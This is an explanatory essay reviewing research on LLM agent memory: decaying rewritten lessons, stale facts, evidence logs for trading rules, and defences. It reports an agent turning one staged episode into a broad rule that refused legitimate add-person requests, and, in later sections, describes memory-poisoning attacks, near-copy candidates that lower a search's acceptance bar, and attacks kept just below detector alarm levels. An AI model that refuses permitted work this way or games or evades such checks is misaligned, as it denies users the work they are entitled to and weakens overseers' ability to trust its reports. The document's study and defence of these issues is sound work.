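A written lesson can stop working because the agent reworded it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, showed this with puzzles based on ARC-AGI, in which the solver infers from examples how to transform a colored grid. They gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 puzzles it had already solved without memory, and the model updated its written lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19.

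The paper's abstract says that GPT-5.4 "fails on 54%" of the puzzles, but its main text says that accuracy fell to 54%, which means it failed on about 46%. The project's web page, Zhang's *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, contains both versions. Ten repeats of the experiment averaged 55.8% solved, so the main text is right.

Even the smaller figure probably overstates the damage. The team chose the 19 puzzles because GPT-5.4 had solved all of them, and some of those successes may have been lucky. In ten new runs on a wider set of 33 puzzles that it could solve without memory, it solved 58.5% on average. If the wider set includes the original 19, the model probably didn't solve all of them every time. With rewritten lessons, it solved 55.1% after one round and 38.5% after ten. Puzzle selection can't explain this drop of about 17 points, because both scores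 come from runs with rewritten lessons.

The team then varied what the agent could do to its lessons and tested it on 50 new puzzles after 400 updates.

| How the agent kept its experience | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No memory | 38.6% |
| Lessons it could rewrite | 43.2% |
| Lessons it could add but not edit or delete | 50.0% |
| Lessons it could add or delete but not edit | 64.0% |
| Lessons it could add without seeing earlier ones | 70.0% |
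| Full past solutions, with no lessons | 76.6% |

With only 50 puzzles, differences of a few points may be due to chance, but the 33-point gap between rewritten lessons and full solutions is far too large for that. Rewritten lessons still did slightly better than no memory in this test, but they lost most of the benefit of the full solutions.

In an example on the web page, one lesson covered puzzles in which the solver should recolor the largest object. Its first version mentioned maximum size, but after 50 rounds it referred only to "a derived per-object numeric attribute", so a reader could no longer tell that the attribute was size.

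Zhang and colleagues also let four newer models inspect, revise and delete their memories freely. All four improved at first, then declined from their best checkpoint to the last one. Part of each decline is luck, because the best checkpoint was selected for its high score. With ten independent checkpoints and a standard deviation of about five points, the best score would average nearly eight points above the true level. The declines of 10 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and 12 for GPT-5.5 are therefore weak evidence that those models got worse, but the 22-point declines for GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are harder to attribute to luck.

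A lesson that decays this way can look like an expired one, because its success rate falls after a good start. An agent that has kept the original wording can tell which has happened by trying both versions on the same tasks. If the original still works, the environment hasn't changed and the agent should restore it. It should also keep a separate record for each wording, because successes under the old wording don't show that the new one works.

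### Noticing that a memory is out of date

Sometimes the evidence against a memory is a statement rather than a run of noisy outcomes. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice such statements. In one example, a user says they cycle to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The user never says they have stopped cycling, but the assistant should no longer make plans that assume they cycle.

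The benchmark has 400 scenarios hidden in long conversation histories, with three questions about each. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% correctly overall, and GPT-5.4 answered 15.7%. The table shows that Gemini's score depended heavily on how the question was asked.

| Type of question | New statement concerns the same fact | New statement concerns a related fact |
|---|---|---|
| Asks directly whether the old fact still holds | 92% | 69% |
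| Mentions neither the old fact nor the new one | 71% | 55% |
| Assumes the old fact still holds | 30% | 14% |

Gemini often recognized that a fact was out of date when asked, but accepted the same fact when a user took it for granted. LightMem, a memory system, retrieved the new statement for 77.5% of the questions that assumed the old fact, but still answered 99% of those incorrectly.

CUPMEM, a prototype from the same study, checks old memories whenever new information arrives and marks the outdated ones before anyone asks a question. It raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. With CUPMEM, the model correctly answered about 90% of the direct questions and about three-quarters of those that assumed the old fact. On questions that mentioned neither the old fact nor the new one, it scored only 32% and 43%, below Gemini 3.1 Pro without the prototype.

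STALE doesn't measure false alarms, because every scenario contains an outdated memory. A system that distrusted everything old would do well on two of the three kinds of question. Some scenarios are also debatable. In one, a scorpion driven indoors by dry heat and found in the user's boot counts as proof that the user no longer lives in Portland, although the user might be traveling.

A later test by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, includes memories that should stay valid. Their system records which memories depend on others. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, it marks the old address as replaced and flags the restaurant suggestions that relied on it, but keeps the text of both. The system made 3 errors in 300 answers with this step and 11 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also gave the system the links between memories,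 which an ordinary agent would have to find for itself.

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors over 50 sessions in which some facts changed and others didn't. The table shows three of the paper's ten memory systems, all using the model GPT-6 Luna.

| Memory system | Stored facts lost | Changed facts answered with an old value |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps every conversation and searches it | 0% | 54% |
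| Repeatedly consolidates its memory | 97% | 4% |
| Model manages its own notes | 9% | 6% |

Keeping everything preserved the facts but often returned old versions, while repeated consolidation lost more facts but returned old versions less often. Letting the model manage its own notes avoided most of both errors, but how well this worked depended on the model. With the older GPT-4o-mini, this method lost 76% of stored facts and gave an old value for 50% of changed ones. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the figures were 1% and 4%. Recent models can therefore keep simple facts current when users state the changes. All the systems did worse when the agent had to use a fact in a task than when it had to answer a question about it.

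### An evidence log for each rule

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Feedback Loop*, present a design that stores each rule separately from the evidence about it. Most of the team works at Amazon Web Services. They built the system for outcomes that are noisy and change over time, and tested it on stock forecasts. It repeats four steps:

1. The agent makes about 16 predictions, using its active rules.
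2. Once the outcomes are known, a critic compares the agent's reasoning with that of the same model without rules, and judges which rules helped or hurt.
3. A proposer adds these judgments to each rule's log and writes new rules for errors that no existing rule covers.
4. A curator reads the logs, deactivates rules that keep failing, and updates a set of "skills", which explain which rules to prefer, what to do when rules conflict, and when to make no prediction.

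The critic, proposer and curator are all language models. They can add to a log but can't edit or delete existing entries. A deactivated rule no longer appears in the agent's prompt, but it and its log stay in storage. This is the archive described earlier, with the reasons for each decision attached. The design also avoids the problem with rewriting, because a reworded rule becomes a new rule with its own log.

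The comparison in the second step is valuable because it shows the critic what the agent would have predicted without its rules. This is easy to do in trading, where a forecast doesn't change the price. But when a prompt contains several rules, the critic has to guess which of them changed the prediction, and it already knows the outcome when it guesses. Xiong and colleagues' deletion results show how much harm an unreliable judge can do.

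The agent studied 20-day price charts for Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, and predicted each stock's direction over the next five days. It learned from data for 2013 to 2016, and the team tested it on data for 2017. They compared the full design against versions with no lessons, with rules the agent added but never removed, and with rules it scored and rewrote. The figures after ± are standard deviations across five runs.

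| Method | Correct direction | Average return per trade | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lessons | 51.2% ± 2.2 | 0.16% | 0.53 ± 0.38 |
| Rules never removed | 46.3% ± 2.9 | −0.08% | −0.12 ± 0.32 |
| Rules scored and rewritten | 51.1% ± 1.8 | 0.14% | 0.36 ± 0.18 |
| Full design | 56.5% ± 1.0 | 0.33% | 1.00 ± 0.30 |

Cui and colleagues conclude that the same experience can harm or help an agent, depending on how it manages its rules.

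### Checking the trading result

The spread across runs makes the results look more certain than they are. All five runs used the same 2017 prices, so the spread measures the model's own randomness, not how the methods would do in another year. The paper calls them "evaluation runs", which suggests they also shared one set of learned rules. If so, a lucky set would have looked good in all five.

With only one year of returns, each Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1. The difference between two methods' ratios is less noisy if they make similar trades. But even if the returns of the full design and the agent without lessons had a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.45, nearly as large as the measured difference of 0.47.

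The accuracy figures have the same weakness. A year has about 50 separate five-day periods, which gives about 250 predictions across five stocks. If the agents with and without lessons disagreed on 40% of those predictions, the 5.3-point gain would have a standard error of 4 points, or more if the five stocks tended to move together. The 10-point gap between the full design and the version that never removed rules is stronger evidence, though it still comes from one year.

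Selection luck may have contributed too. Among four independent strategies with no real edge, the best has an expected Sharpe ratio of 1.03 over one year. The team designed one method and used the others for comparison, so that figure doesn't directly apply here. But the paper doesn't report how many versions of the design they tried, so a reader can't calculate the right correction.

A more serious problem is that the paper doesn't compare the agent with simply holding the stocks. All five rose by about a third or more in 2017, and by about 45% on average. Holding them would have earned roughly 0.7% every five trading days, about twice the full design's average return per trade. The Sharpe ratio from holding them would have been above 1.00 unless volatility exceeded about 45% a year, and 2017 was a calm year. If five-day returns had a standard deviation of about 2.5%, always predicting a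 rise would have been right about 60% of the time. The full design may therefore have done better than the other agents partly by predicting more rises.

The learned skills fit that explanation. Three of the six concern price recoveries after a fall, and such skills tend to pay off in a rising market. The team acknowledges that the market mostly rose over the whole period from 2013 to 2017.

Leakage could also have helped. Qwen3-VL-235B made the forecasts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as critic, proposer and curator. Both models date from long after 2017, the test year, so their training data may cover it. Leakage through Qwen could have helped every method, including the agent without lessons. But leakage through Claude may also have steered the rules it wrote from the earlier years toward the kinds of trade that worked in 2017.

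The rules rest on little evidence. The system produced at least 17 rules from a learning phase of about eight batches, or roughly 130 predictions. For two of the six skills, the cited evidence comes from a single batch.

The experiment also didn't test the design's main advantage. The agent's rules stayed fixed throughout 2017, so the curator never had to respond to a change during the test. No deactivated rule came back into use when old conditions returned, and the experiment didn't compare deactivating rules with deleting them. Testing this advantage would require several changes in conditions, including at least one return to earlier ones, and two agents that differ only in whether they deactivate or delete failed rules.

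More of the support for evidence logs comes from the puzzle study, in which agents did better when they couldn't edit their lessons, and from Xiong and colleagues, who improved results by deleting records with poor outcomes when the scores were accurate. A log is also easy to keep, and nearly every method in the earlier sections needs one.

The curator gives old and new log entries equal weight, which the team lists as a limitation. If a rule succeeded in 130 of its first 200 uses but only 10 of the next 20, its overall success rate is still 64%, which gives a curator that looks only at the total little reason to deactivate it. Because the log keeps entries in order, the agent can run Page's detector on them or give recent ones more weight without losing the older evidence.

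## How an agent or an attacker can distort the test

Researchers usually correct for selection luck after a search has ended, when the list of trials can no longer change. If an agent calculates the acceptance bar during its search and uses it to decide what to accept and when to stop, each new trial moves the bar, sometimes down. Other people can also distort the test by controlling some of the outcomes the agent learns from.

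### How mediocre candidates lower the bar

Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, studies trading searches that update the bar after every trial:

bar = √V × K(N)

V is the variance of all the scores so far. K(N) is the expected-maximum formula, which gives 2.53 for 100 trials.

Every new trial raises K(N) slightly, but a trial with an average score lowers V. Suppose the agent has run N trials and the next one scores exactly the average. The squared distances from the average still add up to the same total, but the agent now divides that total by N instead of N − 1. V therefore shrinks by a factor of (N − 1)/N, and √V falls by a fraction of about 1/(2N). K(N) grows roughly like √(2 ln N), so it rises by a fraction of only 1/(2N ln N). The net change, as a fraction of the bar, is

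change ≈ −(1/2N) × (1 − 1/ln N)

This is negative from the third trial onward. With 100 trials, adding one average candidate lowers √V by 0.50% and raises K(N) by 0.11%, so the bar falls by about 0.4%.

At 100 trials, any score within a little less than one standard deviation of the average lowers the bar, and about 60% of ordinary scores are that close. In a normal search, the scores further out offset this, but they no longer do if the agent keeps submitting near-copies of a mediocre candidate.

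In the running example, the bar for 100 useless rules is 67.9%, so a rule needs 34 successes out of 50. If the agent adds 100 near-copies of an average rule, scored on the same outcomes, and each succeeds 25 times, the bar falls to 63.8%. A rule then needs only 32 successes, the same number as in an ordinary test of a single rule.

An agent could do this unintentionally, since a language model that makes small edits to a weak strategy produces near-copies. Replacing N with the effective number of trials would make the problem worse, because near-copies would then lower both parts of the formula. Gençay therefore uses the full count during the search.

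### Two defenses and a remaining incentive

One defense is to set a minimum for V before the search starts. Gençay used 0.12, based on earlier searches, so the bar after 100 trials is a Sharpe ratio of at least 0.88. For success rates, the minimum can be the spread that chance alone produces, which is 7.1 percentage points for 50 uses. With that minimum, the 100 near-copies would raise the bar to 69.6% instead of lowering it.

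The other defense is to keep the threshold at the highest value it has reached, so that near-copies can't lower it. But a few unusually scattered scores early in the search can then leave it too high for the rest of the search.

Even then, the agent has some reason to avoid exploring. Gençay's system checks the best candidate against the bar again at the end of the search. If the agent already has a candidate above the bar, an unusual new one could permanently raise the bar so that the best candidate no longer clears it, while a near-copy carries little risk. But the agent gains little from submitting near-copies, because an average candidate can never become the new best, and near-copies will make up a growing share of the log.

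Zhang's research system with the one-use holdout refuses near-copies before they count as trials, and admits at most two candidates from any family of similar ideas. Its discovery tests use thresholds fixed in advance, so near-copies can't lower them. But the thresholds also don't rise with the number of candidates, so the system relies on its later stages to catch candidates that passed by luck.

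Gençay tested both defenses on 12 recorded sequences of trials, adding 30 near-copies with near-average scores after the thirtieth trial. The unprotected bar fell by a median of 0.18 in Sharpe ratio. With a minimum V, it fell by 0.05, and the never-falling bar didn't move. After the near-copies, a candidate passed the unprotected bar in four of the 12 sequences, compared with one sequence under each defense.

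There is little evidence that language models learn to exploit the effect. Near-copies made up 69% of the model's candidates when it saw a bar that could fall, 65% when it saw only raw scores, and 64% with a bar that never fell. Each figure is the median of only three searches, and the difference between 69% and 65% nearly disappeared when Gençay used a stricter or looser definition of a near-copy.

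### What the searches reported

In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5 proposed trading strategies, received feedback on their backtests and proposed new strategies. Gençay ran 53 searches of up to 100 candidates each, most of them on 453 US stocks, with 2017–2021 as the in-sample period and 2022–2025 as the out-of-sample period. Other searches used exchange-traded funds or data from company accounts.

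All 16 searches without a bar reported a strategy. Of the 37 with a bar, 36 reported "no certifiable discovery". The one strategy that passed had an out-of-sample Sharpe ratio of 0.58, with a 95% interval from −0.29 to 1.54. In every search, the selected strategy's out-of-sample interval included zero.

These intervals are wide, typically 0.9 on either side of the estimate. Even a strategy with Berkshire Hathaway's long-run ratio of 0.79 would produce an interval that includes zero about 60% of the time. The results therefore rule out only large advantages. In the searches that used company accounts, the median out-of-sample ratio was 0.77 without a bar, and the bar rejected everything in the three matching searches. The experiment can't show whether those rejections were right.

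Luck could explain the single pass as well as Gençay's interpretation, which is that the bar can separate strong records from weak ones. With 100 independent worthless strategies, the best should beat the bar in about 44% of searches, because the bar is set at the average best score. But these searches had only 6 to 8 independent strategies per hundred trials, according to Gençay's effective rank, which uses the eigenvalues of the return data to count independent sources of variation. With seven independent strategies and a bar set for 100, the best would pass by luck in about 4% of searches, or one or two out of 37. This estimate is rough because similar candidates also reduce the measured spread.

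Two other measures gave higher counts. The Kish effective size, which depends on the average correlation between candidates, gave 10 to 32, and a count of distinct hypotheses gave 22 to 44. All three suggest that the searches explored much less than their trial counts imply.

A search can also use the bar to decide when to stop. In three searches, Gençay's system stopped once the bar had been at or above the best score for three trials in a row. All three ended after 8 or 9 trials and certified nothing, the same result as nearly all the full-length searches. Each cost about $0.10, compared with $1.80 for a full-length search.

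That saving is worthwhile only if few candidates work. If one in ten works, the first eight will all fail 43% of the time. Unlike Zheng in the simulations described earlier, Gençay didn't plant any strategies known to work, so the study can't measure how many good strategies the bar rejects or early stopping would miss.

### Planted experiences

An attacker can lead an agent to record a false lesson by controlling something the agent reads or a task it performs. The agent writes the lesson itself, so it may trust that lesson as much as any other. This is called experience poisoning, or memory poisoning when the false content goes into a memory store.

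In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how long one poisoned observation affects an agent. For each of five memory systems, they added misleading text to a single tool result, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. With the basic text, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 8% to 21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. Tailoring the text to each system raised the range to between 9% and 46%.

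In longer runs that mixed several kinds of work, four of the five systems followed the planted text less often as more sessions passed. The fifth, Letta, stayed at about 15%, probably because it keeps some of its memory permanently in view. When the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, the planted text affected between 0% and 5.3% of tasks, and none of Letta's. A low rate can still be harmful, since one system with 5.3% of tasks affected had at least one affected task in 45% of its runs.

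Tests on empty memories may therefore exaggerate the danger of memory poisoning. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) similarly criticizes an earlier attack, whose reported success rates of above 70% on most datasets came from largely idealized settings.

Planted content can also spread. When an agent acts on it, the memory system may store a record of that action, which then looks like further support. With the tailored text, in between 37% and 63% of the later tasks where the agent retrieved planted content, it retrieved at least one entry written or rewritten after the original. All these entries together are only one piece of evidence, as with the copied task records described earlier.

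An attacker can poison an agent's experience without including any false statements. In *OEP*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave agents unusual cases whose solutions were correct but didn't apply to ordinary tasks. The agents turned these solutions into general rules. The accuracy of a GPT-4o agent that learned from its experience fell from 91% to 40% on math problems and from 87% to 43% on medical questions. The attack had little effect when ordinary cases made up most of the batch the agent was learning from.

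A language model that checked inputs for errors and harmful content reduced the success rates of four other attacks to below 15%, but this attack still succeeded 40% of the time on math. Two other defenses checked whether the rule would hold more widely. The table shows how often the attack succeeded against each defense.

| Defense | Math | Medicine | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 52% | 72% |
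| Look for a wider range of cases before saving the rule | 37% | 27% | 46% |
| Have several agents debate the rule first | 29% | 21% | 31% |

Looking for more cases is a form of out-of-sample testing, and it helps for the same reason it helps against lucky lessons. But an agent that already has a strong view of the rule could still choose or interpret the new cases badly, so a fixed set of test tasks would be safer.

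When an agent retrieves several memories at once, it also has to find out which one is causing the harm. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replays the rest of a task twice from the same point, once with the original memories and once with the suspect instruction removed from one of them, and compares the actions and outcomes. Doing this for every memory before every action would be too slow, so *DriftGuard* uses the replays to train a model that estimates the risk directly.

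*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that existing defenses against prompt injection (hidden instructions in material an agent reads) only partly protect against memory poisoning.

### Changes too slow to trigger an alarm

An attacker can also make a rule worse while keeping the evidence below the alarm level. Page's detector, set to detect a fall in the success rate from 65% to 50%, tends to move toward an alarm only when the rate is below 57.6%. An attacker with enough control over the outcomes could hold the rate near that level indefinitely without triggering an alarm, and the agent would lose about seven successes in every 100 uses.

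Engineers who protect sensors calculate this kind of loss in advance. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) uses "zero alarm" attacks as a benchmark for the most damage an attacker can do while staying below the threshold. An agent can use the same calculation to choose its detectors. If it adds a second detector tuned to catch a fall to 60%, the attacker has to keep the success rate above about 62.5%, and the loss shrinks to 2.5 successes per 100 uses.

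Reducing false alarms lets an attacker do more before the detector raises an alarm. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) notes that a strict limit on false alarms requires a high alarm level. Page's detector allows 19 failures in a row before it raises an alarm when the alarm level is 6.9, compared with ten when it is 3.6.

Faster forgetting makes slow attacks easier if the agent keeps updating its estimate of what is normal. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyzes a detector that stores the average of past data, flags any point beyond a set distance from it, and updates the average with the points it accepts. An attacker can gradually shift the average by repeatedly adding points just inside that limit.

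If the detector always gives its current average the weight of n points, each point an attacker adds moves the average by r/n, so i points move it by (i/n)r. If the detector instead starts with n points and keeps every point added, each new point counts for less than the one before, and i points move the average by at most r ln(1 + i/n). With n = 100, an attacker needs 300 points to move the average by 3r in the first case and about 1,900 in the second.

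Keeping everything would also stop the detector from adapting to real changes. Kloft and Laskov show that limiting the attacker's share of the data, or stopping learning when too many normal cases trigger alarms, greatly reduces what an attacker can achieve. A sales agent could similarly limit how much one customer's replies count toward any rule. The fixed baseline that helps against slow declines also helps here, because an attacker can't move it.

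Written memories can shift in the same way. According to *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an agent's later entries gradually become consistent with the poisoned ones, until a filter can't tell them apart from legitimate memories. Each update may look reasonable by itself. To notice the shift, the agent has to compare its current rules with a much older copy.

Some real changes escape detection because of their pattern rather than their size. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that commonly used detectors miss certain patterns of change, so a rule may have stopped working even if no detector has raised an alarm.

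### Staged failures

An attacker who wants an agent to drop a sound rule can make the rule fail a few times. The agent may then conclude that the environment has changed, especially if it gives recent outcomes extra weight.

The next table compares this with planting successes. In the middle column, a useless rule starts with 20 planted successes and an estimated success rate of 100%, and its genuine outcomes then succeed half the time. In the last column, a working rule has succeeded in 130 of 200 uses. The agent drops either rule when the rule's estimated success rate falls to the default method's 55%.

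| How the agent weighs outcomes | Genuine uses before it drops the useless rule | Staged failures in a row before it drops the working rule |
|---|---|---|
| All equally | 180 | 37 |
| Discounting with γ = 0.98 | 114 | 9 |
| Discounting with γ = 0.95 | 45 | 4 |

Forgetting old outcomes faster limits the effect of planted successes, because genuine outcomes soon replace them, but it makes staged failures more damaging because the rule's long good record also loses weight. Sensitive detectors are also more vulnerable to staged failures, since a lower alarm level lets an attacker trigger them with fewer failures.

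A false change can also interfere with the response to a real one. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes how poisoned data can make a system adapt too slowly, too much or in the wrong direction.

One staged failure can make an agent refuse legitimate requests if the agent turns it into a broad prohibition. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, tested a defense called SED, which writes security rules after harmful episodes. They staged an episode in which hidden text led an agent to add an outsider to a private channel. SED correctly judged this harmful but often wrote a rule against adding people in general. The agent completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite someone before the episode, but only 18 afterward. It still blocked the original attack, and its performance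 on unrelated tasks didn't change.

During later ordinary use, success on the legitimate requests recovered to about 60–65%, but the rule stayed in memory. This resembles the hot stove effect, because an agent that refuses a request never learns that the request was safe. Discounting a prohibition's record after each use doesn't help when the prohibition prevents further uses.

Noor and Jiang tried two ways to narrow the rules. The first showed SED a similar but legitimate request alongside the harmful episode. The second tested each proposed rule on automatically generated legitimate requests before saving it. In a second set of runs, success after the attack rose from 52% to 82% with the first method and 88% with the second, though the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. With another model, gpt-oss-120b, the first method did better, at 72% compared with 60%.

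Three newer models ignored the hidden text, so SED had no harmful episode to learn from. But Noor and Jiang found that SED's judge sometimes labeled legitimate actions as harmful, which can produce the same kind of rule without an attacker. *Membrane* (2026), which describes the defense that inspired the first method, also found that poisoning mainly increases wrongful refusals. With 20% of the feedback poisoned, wrongful refusals rose from 10.8% to 15.4%, while the success rate of harmful requests rose from 2.1% to 2.5%.

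When a sound rule suddenly starts to fail, an agent should check whether the failures share a source, such as one customer or website. If they do, it should retest the rule on tasks that source can't influence. If the rule still works there, the agent can keep using it for those tasks and treat the suspect source separately.
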